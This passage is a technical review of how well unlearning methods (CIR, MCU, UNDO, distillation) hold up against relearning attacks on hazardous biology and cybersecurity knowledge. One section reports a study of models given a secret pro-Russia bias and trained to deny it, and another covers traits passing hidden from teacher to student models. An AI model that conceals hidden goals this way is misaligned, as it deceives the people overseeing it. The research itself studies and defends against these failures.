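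They explain this by saying that unlearning had hardly changed these networks' weights. They measured the distance between the weights before and after unlearning, and the networks that recovered most generally had the smallest distances. They also blended the original network's weights with those of other networks in varying proportions. Blends with the SCRUB network worked well at every proportion, while blends with the filtered network worked badly, which suggests that retraining ends in a separate region of possible weights.

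Weight-distance regularisation therefore rewards distance directly. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the loss in words. In symbols, with $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the added term, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dist}}=\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert.$$

The objective doesn't include the forget set. Its second term pushes the weights away from their starting point regardless of what they store, and its first term restores only what the retained examples need. The method is therefore closer to partial retraining than to gradient ascent. A cruder version, weight distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Adding enough noise would be equivalent to starting from fresh weights, as distillation does with more computation.

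The clearest figures come from Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned each network on the retained photographs plus ten of the forgotten ones, then tested it on the rest of the forgotten ones. The filtered model got 64.2 per cent right, the weight-distance network 75.8 and the SCRUB network 94.2. The weight-distance method thus closed about 60 per cent of the gap between SCRUB and the filtered model, and its accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 1.9 points below the filtered model's. Strangely, before any fine-tuning it had classified 84.4 per cent of the forgotten photographs correctly, compared with 67.5 for the filtered model, so someone who tested only its outputs would have concluded that it had barely unlearned anything.

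The loss of accuracy was greater on CIFAR-10. After weight distortion and fine-tuning on the retained pictures, the network got about 90 per cent of test pictures right, compared with nearly 94 for a network that unlearning had barely changed. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. Most of their unlearning runs took about 2.5 hours, compared with 3 for the original training, so they saved little time over simply retraining. Weight distortion was an exception, because one pass through the data gave it nearly as much resistance as a hundred.

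It is unclear how well these results extend to larger networks. On ResNet-34, which has about 21 million parameters, weight-distance regularisation no longer resisted retraining. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect this was because they reused the smaller network's settings without adjusting them. Even ResNet-34 is hundreds of times smaller than the language models in the held-out fact tests.

Moving the weights far from their original values also doesn't by itself remove information. Renumbering the neurons in a layer moves the weights a long way but changes neither the outputs nor what the network stores. A large distance is at best a sign that training has rebuilt part of the network, and a developer who maximises distance could increase it without causing any rebuilding.

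### Leaving shared directions out of the update

Sondej and Yang blame the direction of the edits. Training can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the pattern that an answer follows "is". In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they compared the weight changes that unlearning would make for different sentences. The change for the Paris sentence depended more on the sentence's form than on the fact. On a similarity score where 1 means the same direction, it scored 0.84 against the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 0.16 against the change for the same fact in Russian.

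If so, unlearning mostly breaks general mechanisms that many facts use. An attacker who trains the model on other facts repairs those mechanisms, which also restores the supposedly forgotten facts. This would explain why retraining on T recovers V.

Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and retrained each model. Unlearning tended to survive retraining if it happened before the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent, but retraining could usually reverse any later unlearning. They found this threshold by trial and error on the same runs, so the exact figure needs testing elsewhere. Deeb and Roger had allowed much more damage, with a 5 per cent limit on lost accuracy.

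Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), changes how training computes each update. For a table of weights $W$ in an MLP, the ordinary update from one token multiplies the gradient $g$ at the table's output by the activation $a$ at its input:

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,a^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. On another input $b$, this edit changes the output by $-\eta\,g\,(a\cdot b)$. It therefore affects every fact whose activation overlaps with $a$, just as overlapping keys caused trouble in the two-fact memory.

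Suppose the sentence about France produces the activation $(5,1,0)$ and the one about Spain produces $(5,0,1)$. The numbers are invented, and the first entry represents "this is about a capital". The two activations have an overlap of 25, and the France activation has an overlap of 26 with itself, so an edit aimed at France changes the output for Spain 96 per cent as much as the output for France. If the editor first removes the shared direction from $a$, leaving $(0,1,0)$, the edit still changes the output for France but no longer affects Spain.

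Nobody has labelled the directions in a real model, so CIR assumes that common directions are irrelevant to the fact. It collects activations on the forget set, finds their average and the 24 directions along which they vary most (the leading principal components), and projects all of these out of $a$. It does the same to $g$ with 36 directions. The update becomes

$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{CIR}}=-\eta\,(P_g\,g)\,(P_a\,a)^{\top},$$

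where $P_g$ and $P_a$ are the two projections. CIR recomputes the directions after every pass through the forget set.

The procedure works with any unlearning loss. When Sondej and Yang used losses based on outputs, the model stopped recalling the answers but still recognised them among multiple-choice options. They had more success with a loss on the MLPs' own outputs, which they call MLP breaking:

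$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MB}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\frac{\max\big(0,\;m_\theta(x)\cdot m_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)}{N^{2}}\right].$$

Here $m_\theta(x)$ is an MLP's current output, $m_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is its original output and $N$ is the average length of the original outputs. The loss reaches zero when the current output is at right angles to the original, so it doesn't push the output any further. A retain term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values.

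Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with a selection of Deeb and Roger's hazardous questions and the held-out fact test. They stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent, but allowed the older methods a rise of 3 per cent because they achieved almost nothing within the tighter limit. In biology, the drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best older method, and in cybersecurity it was 30 times as large. CIR took less than 3 seconds per fact on one graphics processor.

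The ratios are less informative than they look. If an older method lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and CIR lowers it by 32, the ratio is 80. If the older method lowered accuracy by another half a point, the ratio would fall by more than half. Another version of the abstract gives ratios of 30 and 6. The absolute accuracies, which an outside group has measured, are more informative.

### Editing the minor components

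Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR and proposed an addition to it. They measured how unlearning and then retraining changed the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B along each principal component. Existing methods mostly changed activations along the leading components, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components, the many directions in which activations vary little between inputs.

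They derive this pattern from a simplified model of training, in which the share of the change along component $k$ that retraining reverses in $T$ steps is roughly

$$r_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^{2}\,T).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component and $c$ is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed 4.5 per cent along the second.

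Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the leading components inside the loss. With $P$ for the projection that removes them, the MLP-breaking version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MCU}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\max\left(0,\;\frac{P m_\theta(x)\cdot P m_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{\lVert P m_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\rVert^{2}}\right)\right].$$

For the cybersecurity questions, $P$ removes 32 directions, including the average activation. For biology, it removes 8. Changes along these directions no longer affect the loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing the minor components. MCU changes the loss and CIR filters the updates, so a developer can use both.

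The table shows accuracy on the held-out fact test before and after retraining. "Years" is the set of historical dates from Deeb and Roger's study, and the last column shows general knowledge (MMLU) in the cybersecurity runs.

| Method | Cybersecurity (%) | Biology (%) | Years (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| MLP breaking alone | 27.3, then 55.8 | 29.9, then 58.8 | 27.0, then 51.5 | 61.8 |
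| With CIR | 20.2, then 37.2 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 32.7, then 39.4 | 65.0 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9, then 31.6 | 22.8, then 26.4 | 25.9, then 30.9 | 64.7 |
| With CIR and sharpness-aware training | 26.2, then 28.5 | 25.9, then 31.4 | 26.6, then 36.9 | 65.3 |

Subtracting the 25 per cent accuracy expected from guessing gives a rough measure of how much knowledge retraining restores. In cybersecurity, retraining restored 94 per cent of the original model's advantage over guessing when MLP breaking was used alone, 37 per cent when CIR was added, and 20 per cent when both CIR and MCU were added. In biology the figures were 87, 12 and 4 per cent. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and the researchers who found this did not invent CIR. MCU without CIR helped very little, with accuracy after retraining at 52.0 per cent in cybersecurity and 57.5 per cent in biology.

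The methods in the table start from different accuracies, so the size of each rebound is hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues therefore also saved the models at every stage of unlearning and picked pairs with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten questions and nearly the same loss on Wikipedia text:

| | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) | Unlearning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, CIR | 23.6 | 38.9 | 96 |
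| Cybersecurity, CIR and MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 | 208 |
| Biology, CIR | 23.2 | 29.6 | 154 |
| Biology, CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 | 231 |

MCU keeps its advantage, but it took up to twice as many steps to reach the same point. The longer training may have moved the weights further, which would itself add resistance to retraining, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Comparing methods whose weights moved the same distance would show whether the advantage comes from MCU itself or from the distance.

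Another control supports the emphasis on leading components. Cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 37.6 per cent when Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions from the loss, and 36.9 per cent when they removed 32 from the middle of the ranking. Both figures are about the same as for CIR alone, so removing just any 32 directions is evidently not enough. On two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, adding MCU lowered accuracy after retraining on all three datasets, although Qwen3-8B still reached 36.4 per cent in cybersecurity.

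Xiao and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which Fan and colleagues had applied to unlearning in 2025. It trains the model so that the unlearning loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly, in the hope that fine-tuning will have to shift them a long way before the knowledge returns. Adding it to NPO made no difference on the cybersecurity dataset, where accuracy after retraining stayed at about 57 per cent. Adding it to CIR gave the lowest accuracy in the table for that dataset, 28.5 per cent, but did worse than MCU on the other two. Xiao and colleagues fairly call its benefits inconsistent, but the cybersecurity result makes it hard to say that MCU is simply better. One of their sharpness-aware rows has identical figures for two datasets, so it probably contains a copying error.

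All these comparisons use few questions. The cybersecurity set has 203 questions and the biology set has 144, and the test uses a fifth of each, or about 41 and 29. The sampling error on a single accuracy could be as high as 7 or 8 points. Testing the methods on the same questions reduces the error in comparisons between them, but a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The difference between MLP breaking with and without CIR is far too large to be due to chance.

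### Resistance, slow training and damage

In a relearning test, a model's accuracy may stay low after retraining because the knowledge is gone, because fine-tuning has become slow, or because unlearning has damaged the model.

In Xiao and colleagues' formula, retraining still reverses changes along minor components, but slowly. In the example with two components, a hundred times as many steps would reverse 99 per cent of the change along the second component too. Xiao and colleagues argue that minor components hold details specific to each example, so the updates from different examples largely cancel and more retraining doesn't help the attacker. They may be right, but the argument relies on the same simplified model of training. It also covers only what an attacker can recover by training on related facts, whereas Deeb and Roger's definition of removal covers every possible attack.

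Other researchers explicitly aim to delay relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends a model's weights with random ones to raise the condition number, a measure of how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. Gradient descent is slow when the curvature is uneven. But the blending also overwrites whatever the weights held, and enough repetitions would make the model indistinguishable from an untrained network. Measuring how fast the model recovers can't separate the effect of overwriting from that of slower training.

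A useful control would be to teach the unlearned model new facts of the same kind. If it learns them as quickly as a filtered model does but still fails to recover the old ones, slow training doesn't explain the failure. Accuracy on T provides some of this information without an extra experiment, because it shows whether the model learned T, but the main results for CIR and MCU include accuracy only on V.

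Damage to general ability is easier to check. It is a serious concern for the weight-distance methods, which resisted retraining but lowered test accuracy, and it can also be a concern for CIR. When Xiao and colleagues combined CIR with RMU on the historical dates, retraining raised accuracy only from 30.7 to 37.4 per cent, but general knowledge had already fallen from 65.1 to 57.1. That run also raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 10 per cent, a hundred times Sondej and Yang's threshold, so their rule that only undisruptive unlearning lasts has exceptions.

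However, a method can damage a model's general knowledge and still fail to withstand retraining. In the biology runs, RMU alone cut general knowledge to 45.5 per cent, yet retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 26.7 to 49.8 per cent. General damage also can't explain the best results, because MLP breaking with CIR and MCU reduced general knowledge by at most 1.3 points on any of the three datasets.

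A more specific kind of damage could escape these checks. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for it by dividing text into three sets: the material to be forgotten, neighbouring material from the same subject that the model should keep, and general text. For each set $C$, they measure how sensitive the loss $\ell$ is to every weight, and compare the original weights $\theta$ with the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

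$$F_i(C;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in C}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad \Delta(C)=\frac{\lVert F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert}.$$

If $\Delta$ is below 1.5 per cent for all three sets, they class the edit as having no effect. If general text shifts at least three quarters as much as the forget set or its neighbours, whichever shifts more, they normally call the edit globally destructive. In the remaining cases, they call the edit partially localised if the forget set shifts more than its neighbours, and "collateral dominant" if it doesn't.

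They applied this to 12 methods and four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted hazardous text by 7.05 per cent, neighbouring text by 6.04 and general text by 0.24, so it counts as partially localised. Adaptive RMU, a variant, shifted hazardous text by 6.43 per cent and neighbouring text by 6.62, which puts it in the collateral class. The margins of error on neighbouring text exceed one percentage point, so this difference in class may be noise.

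Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, gives a much clearer result. RMU left it unchanged on general text but multiplied it by around 100 on neighbouring text that the model was supposed to keep. Sondej and Yang used loss on Wikipedia text to decide when to stop unlearning, as did Xiao and colleagues. That kind of check would have missed the damage Ataee and Triantafillou found. CIR should do better because it is designed to leave shared directions alone, but TRIAGE's 12 methods don't include CIR, MCU or weight-distance regularisation. A shift in sensitivity also doesn't prove that knowledge has gone.

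The CIR and MCU studies measure accuracy as the average probability that the model gives to the right option, which adds a further uncertainty. A model that gives 31 per cent to the right option and 23 per cent to each of the other three would score 31, close to chance, even though it ranks the right answer first every time. Unlearning that only made the model less confident could therefore be mistaken for removing the knowledge. Retraining on T may restore most of that confidence, in which case the scoring problem has only a small effect. Reporting how often the model ranks the right option first would resolve this uncertainty.

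### Whether the gap to a filtered model is closing

For isolated facts in models of about 8 billion parameters, resistance to retraining appears to be improving quickly. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a model unlearned with gradient ascent, a typical method when Deeb and Roger published in late 2024, recovered to 57.0 per cent accuracy in cybersecurity after retraining, almost exactly its original level. CIR, from September 2025, reduced this to 37.2 per cent, and adding MCU in May 2026 reduced it to 31.6 per cent. These improvements took roughly a year and a half and caused very little loss of general knowledge.

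But neither study includes a filtered language model, so the remaining gap is unknown, and it may be smaller than it looks. Sondej and Yang found that the longest option was correct for 52 per cent of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the other questions. A filtered model could also use this cue, so it might score above 25 per cent on V. Siddiqui and colleagues did have filtered models, and found a remaining gap of 11.6 points on Imagenette.

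The results are weaker when the target is a behaviour. *RepSelect* (2026), which uses the same kind of projection as CIR, was tested on three models and five datasets. In all 15 combinations, it reduced the probability of the unwanted answer, measured after retraining, at least four times as much as the best alternative. On a dataset about animal abuse, however, the reduction was only 13 per cent per token. *RepSelect* points out that this compounds to a thousandfold reduction over a 50-token answer, but that applies only to one exact wording, and the model could still express the same content in other words. Sondej and Yang had expected tendencies to be harder to remove than facts, because the directions behind a tendency are common across many texts and CIR leaves common directions alone.

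That design choice also limits what we can conclude about storage from CIR's success. CIR finds its "irrelevant" directions in the forget set. If the forget set consists of a few hundred questions about viruses, whatever those questions have in common, including a general understanding of virology, counts as irrelevant and stays in the model. CIR can therefore remove the details that distinguish one fact from another, which supports the missing-technique explanation for such facts. It isn't designed to remove the knowledge that hazardous and ordinary biology share, where a limit would be most likely to appear.

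## Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

CIR and MCU edit a network that already holds the unwanted knowledge. Distillation leaves that network behind and trains a new one, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the old one, the teacher. If the teacher's outputs no longer show the unwanted knowledge, the student may never acquire it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this idea on models small enough to train from scratch. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who planted TOFU facts in chosen value vectors.)

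### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues first trained a model with 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the material to be forgotten. To serve as an ideal teacher, they trained a filtered model with the same architecture on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the filtered model's outputs on text in both languages. One, here called the pretrained student, started from the model that knew Korean. The other, the fresh student, started from random weights.

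The loss was the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{student}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It reaches zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. It fell close to zero for both students, so both predicted Korean text about as badly as a model that had never read any.

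Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the filtered model on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates and, at each point in training, kept the result that was best for the attacker. The pretrained student regained Korean much faster than the filtered model learned it, while the fresh student learned it at about the filtered model's pace.

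In the arithmetic experiment, the models had 300 million parameters and trained on a mixture of English text, equations and word problems. They were meant to keep addition and subtraction and forget multiplication and division. Again, the pretrained student recovered the forgotten skills quickly and the fresh student did not.

In both tasks, the filtered model supplies the comparison that most relearning tests lack.

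### How equal outputs can hide different weights

A hypothetical network with two weights shows how such a difference can arise. Its output is the product $uv$, where $v$ holds an answer and $u$ controls whether that answer reaches the output. The right answer is 3. The pretrained student has $v=3$ and the fresh student has $v=0.1$, but both have $u=0$, so both output 0.

We then fine-tune both students on the right answer, using the loss $\tfrac12(uv-3)^2$ and a step size of 0.1. One step of gradient descent raises $u$ by $0.1\times(3-uv)\times v$. In the pretrained student, $u$ rises by 0.9 and the output jumps to 2.7. In the fresh student, $u$ rises by 0.03 and the output reaches only 0.003. Both gave the same output before this step, but the pretrained student already had a large $v$ and only needed to raise $u$ to use it.

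The two real students had the same architecture, teacher, training text and loss, and differed only in their starting weights. The gap in relearning speed must therefore come from something in the weights that doesn't show in the outputs. The architecture can't be the obstacle, because the fresh student ended up both behaving and relearning like the filtered model, so this kind of network can hold English without Korean. The difficulty is in removing Korean from weights that already encode both languages.

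It also makes sense that matching the teacher's outputs didn't remove all of the unwanted knowledge from the student. Once their probabilities agree, the gradient is zero, so training stops changing the weights even if some of that knowledge remains. NPO has a similar effect because it shrinks the gradient as the model becomes less likely to produce the text it is meant to forget.

The pretrained student may also have learned faster because it had already trained on 2 billion tokens before distillation began, which might help a network learn any new language. Comparing it with a student that started from a model trained equally long on English and Finnish would show how much of the speed comes from Korean in particular. General experience is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given its size, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it contributed.

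### Unlearn-and-Distill

A developer who already had a filtered model would not need to unlearn anything. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the filtered model with a teacher made by applying an ordinary unlearning method to the original model. They then distilled this teacher into a model with random weights, and they call the combination Unlearn-and-Distill.

They made teachers with gradient difference, RMU, and a method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on text it is meant to forget. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Giving equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a loss of about 12.45, so the teacher's predictions on Korean were close to random guessing.

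With every method and on both tasks, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered model. This was a large improvement over unlearning alone, which differed only in keeping the old weights.

Unlearn-and-Distill also requires much less labelling than filtering, which needs a judgement about every document in the training data. Only the unlearning step needs labelled examples, and in the language experiment these made up less than 0.01 per cent of the training data. The distillation step used the whole training set, including the Korean text, without labels.

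### What a teacher's outputs can give away

The method's success depends on the teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt scored about 80 per cent on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. The teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62 per cent on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division, and its student relearned faster than the other students.

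A teacher can also pass on knowledge through its probabilities, even when the training text doesn't contain it. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and a developer wants a model to forget one of the locations. A harmless sentence in the training text names only the other city. But a teacher that has learned both locations will give each city a high probability at that point in the sentence, and a student that copies those probabilities learns both. This example comes from the discussion under *distillation robustifies unlearning* (2025), the team's post presenting the paper.

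It describes a teacher that has not undergone unlearning, but a teacher that has can also leak the removed ability. In the post's experiment on simple children's stories, the team made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a small student. An attacker could still quickly restore the ability in the student. The team says this would not have happened with filtered data.

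This failure is more informative about the limit explanation than the successes are. Copying a model into fresh weights leaves behind any structure hidden in the old ones, but it can't help if the teacher's predictions on wanted text depend on the unwanted knowledge. The two main experiments used subjects that are unusually easy to separate. A model's predictions on English text hardly depend on whether it has learned Korean. Trees, however, turn up in stories about almost anything, and hazardous virology may be connected with ordinary virology in the same way.

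A commenter on the post questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill differs from filtering the training data. In the commenter's view, an RMU model works like a detector, producing noise when text looks harmful and behaving normally otherwise, so copying it amounts to filtering the data with an automatic classifier and retraining. A member of the team replied that small differences in the teacher's probabilities on harmless text probably matter, but that they hadn't tested this. If the commenter is right, the method is a convenient way to train a model on filtered data, and its success provides very little evidence about whether anyone could have removed the knowledge from the original network.

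### UNDO and the price of partial damage

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise. Their method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) makes the student by damaging the unlearned teacher:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{suppressed}}$ is the teacher's weights, and $N$ is the kind of random noise used to initialize a new network. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the teacher to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the student to match the undamaged teacher.

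Take a weight of 0.8, a random draw of −0.2 and $\beta=0.1$, the value in most of the experiments:

| $\alpha$ | New weight | What the student starts with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | An exact copy of the teacher |
| 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39 | The teacher at half strength, with a little noise |
| 1 | −0.02 | Only noise, at a tenth of the usual size |

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, the student starts from ordinary random weights and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

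Lee and colleagues distilled each damaged student until it regained 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or had trained on the whole training set once. They scored robustness on a scale where 0 means relearning as easily as the unlearned teacher and 1 means relearning as slowly as the filtered model. For instance, if an attack raised the teacher to 80 per cent accuracy, the filtered model to 40 and the UNDO student to 60, the student would score 0.5.

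More damage made the model more robust but required more repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, UNDO achieved little until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. The choice of $\beta$ mattered much less. At $\alpha=0.6$, UNDO withstood 500 steps of relearning better than RepNoise and sharpness-aware training.

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the robustness of a filtered model with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. However, they measure compute in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much computation as running a model once, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. If the batches are equally large, UNDO would use 80 to 107 per cent of the computation needed for retraining. The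 saving may therefore be small or absent, although UNDO still needs far fewer labels.

Damaging the model less reduces the compute needed, but the amount is still substantial. The commenter who compared the method to filtering calculated that a robustness of 0.5 takes around 30 per cent of the compute for training from scratch, and called this "brutally expensive". The team agreed that this was a substantial amount. They had expected full distillation to take much less compute than pretraining, and suggested two possible reasons why it didn't: they had not tuned the distillation loss, and they had trained their original models too briefly, which made the compute for retraining look small by comparison.

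Companies often distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. If a developer already plans to do this, applying an unlearning method first would add little to the total cost.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model they had not trained, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The results were much weaker than on Korean and arithmetic.

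The teachers were made with MaxEnt and RMU, and the finished students were attacked by training them on several mixtures of hazardous and harmless text. In both subjects, the UNDO students relearned more slowly than the teachers. But UNDO also reduced general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and lost knowledge. In the small-scale experiments, UNDO had clearly outperformed them.

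The setting $\alpha=0.6$, which had worked well on the small models, destroyed Gemma's general knowledge beyond repair. After distillation, the accuracy on MMLU was:

| $\alpha$ | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

Lee and colleagues used $\alpha=0.25$ because guessing gives 25 per cent. They blame a shortage of training, since they distilled on only 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of the 2 trillion Google used to train Gemma. At $\alpha=0.6$, the small models had needed about 35 per cent of their original training data for Korean and 20 per cent for arithmetic. The same shares of Gemma's data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. This explanation is plausible, and a developer with the original data could test it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether UNDO works on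 hazardous knowledge with enough compute.

In these runs Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, so they damaged the model only by multiplying every weight by 0.75. That step removes no information, because dividing by 0.75 restores the teacher exactly. Any removal must have happened during the short distillation that followed. They also had no filtered version of Gemma, so we can't place the result on the 0-to-1 scale they used for the small models.

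A different weakness of the small models is that they had learned little. The original 100-million-parameter model had a loss of 4.94 on English, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7 per cent. A network at that level may not have developed the connections between subjects that make unlearning hard in a capable one. The clear results therefore come from models that may be too simple, and the result from the realistic model was unclear.

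### Whether students inherit hidden traits

Unlearn-and-Distill assumes that a student picks up only what the teacher's outputs express. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. The trait transferred only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

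Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about shared starting weights. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let $d$ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. If $d$ is small, their outputs on a text differ by about $Jd$, where the table $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. A step of gradient descent that brings the outputs closer changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

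$$d\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}Jd\big)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\ge 0.$$

Copying the teacher's output therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about, and the student can also acquire the teacher's other traits.

The argument does not apply to a student with random weights, which is too far from the teacher, but an UNDO student may be close enough. With $\beta=0$, it starts at $(1-\alpha)$ times the teacher's weights, so $d$ is $\alpha$ times those weights, and the pull is towards a complete copy of the teacher, including any knowledge that unlearning only hid. This may be one reason why small values of $\alpha$ give little robustness, though they also leave more of the old weights intact, which would have that effect anyway. The relearning tests count any Korean that returned in this way but would not detect other traits.

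Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, provide the closest parallel to hidden knowledge. They used 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each of which had a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to admit it. They distilled each version into the ordinary version of that model, using answers to everyday requests. When asked directly, the teachers admitted their habit in 22 per cent of replies on average, and the students in 65 per cent at their peak. Removing every training example that displayed the habit made no significant difference.

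These students learned what their teachers were concealing more readily than they learned to conceal it. If suppressed knowledge behaved the same way, a student could end up with more of it than its teacher showed. But the teachers were concealing a habit rather than a body of facts, and most of the effect disappeared when Prasanna and colleagues used a student that did not share the teacher's base model, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

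*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that skills can pass between models too. The researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task the base model could not do at all. They then trained a student with the same base to match the teacher's probabilities on lists of words and ordinary instructions, with numbers and task-related words filtered out. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data. When the student trained on the teacher's chosen words instead of its probabilities, its predictions explained none of the variation. UNDO also copies full probabilities, the method that transferred more of the skill here. But this teacher performed its skill openly, whereas an unlearned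 one has been trained not to.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to each table of weights. It disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights, as UNDO does, which would suggest that UNDO avoids the problem. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters.

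Tang and colleagues also found that students could inherit preferences from teachers with different starting weights, training data and architecture. When students trained on number sequences, the effect was usually much smaller than between copies of the same model. Among students that clearly picked up the preference, the median increase was 35 percentage points between copies and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed. When students copied the teacher's full probabilities, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

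The result most relevant to Unlearn-and-Distill is that a student taken from 2,000 steps into its original training acquired almost none of the teacher's preference, while students from step 4,000 onwards could acquire it. A student with random weights should therefore be safe from this transfer at first. But distillation trains it to copy the same teacher throughout, so it might become receptive partway through. The fresh student's slow relearning suggests that this didn't happen with Korean. It could still happen with longer training, or with a trait that is easier to transmit than a language.

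### Whether cheaper removal is possible

Bruce Lee, the paper's lead author, draws a much stronger conclusion in a personal post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He thinks robust unlearning of a finished model may be impossible, at least with reasonable effort, and suspects that no method will achieve it. He argues that the same weights support many abilities, so removing one ability means rebuilding shared structure, and the work this takes is proportional to how much has to change. He thinks removal requires heavy damage to the network, but that such damage is not enough to ensure it.

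This is the middle claim, that no edit to a trained network can remove the information without heavy damage to the network. The experiments support it for one kind of edit, training on outputs, where even a perfect target left the old knowledge easy to recover. They don't test edits that act on the network's internal activations. CIR, which is an edit of that kind, did little damage and made isolated facts much harder to recover. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim, unless a stronger attack can still recover those facts.

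Lee's principle also suggests that the compute needed for unlearning should vary with what is being removed. Korean made up half of the original model's training data, so it isn't surprising that removing it took nearly as much compute as retraining from scratch. If the compute needed depends on how much structure has to change, removing a few hundred facts should take far less than removing a language.

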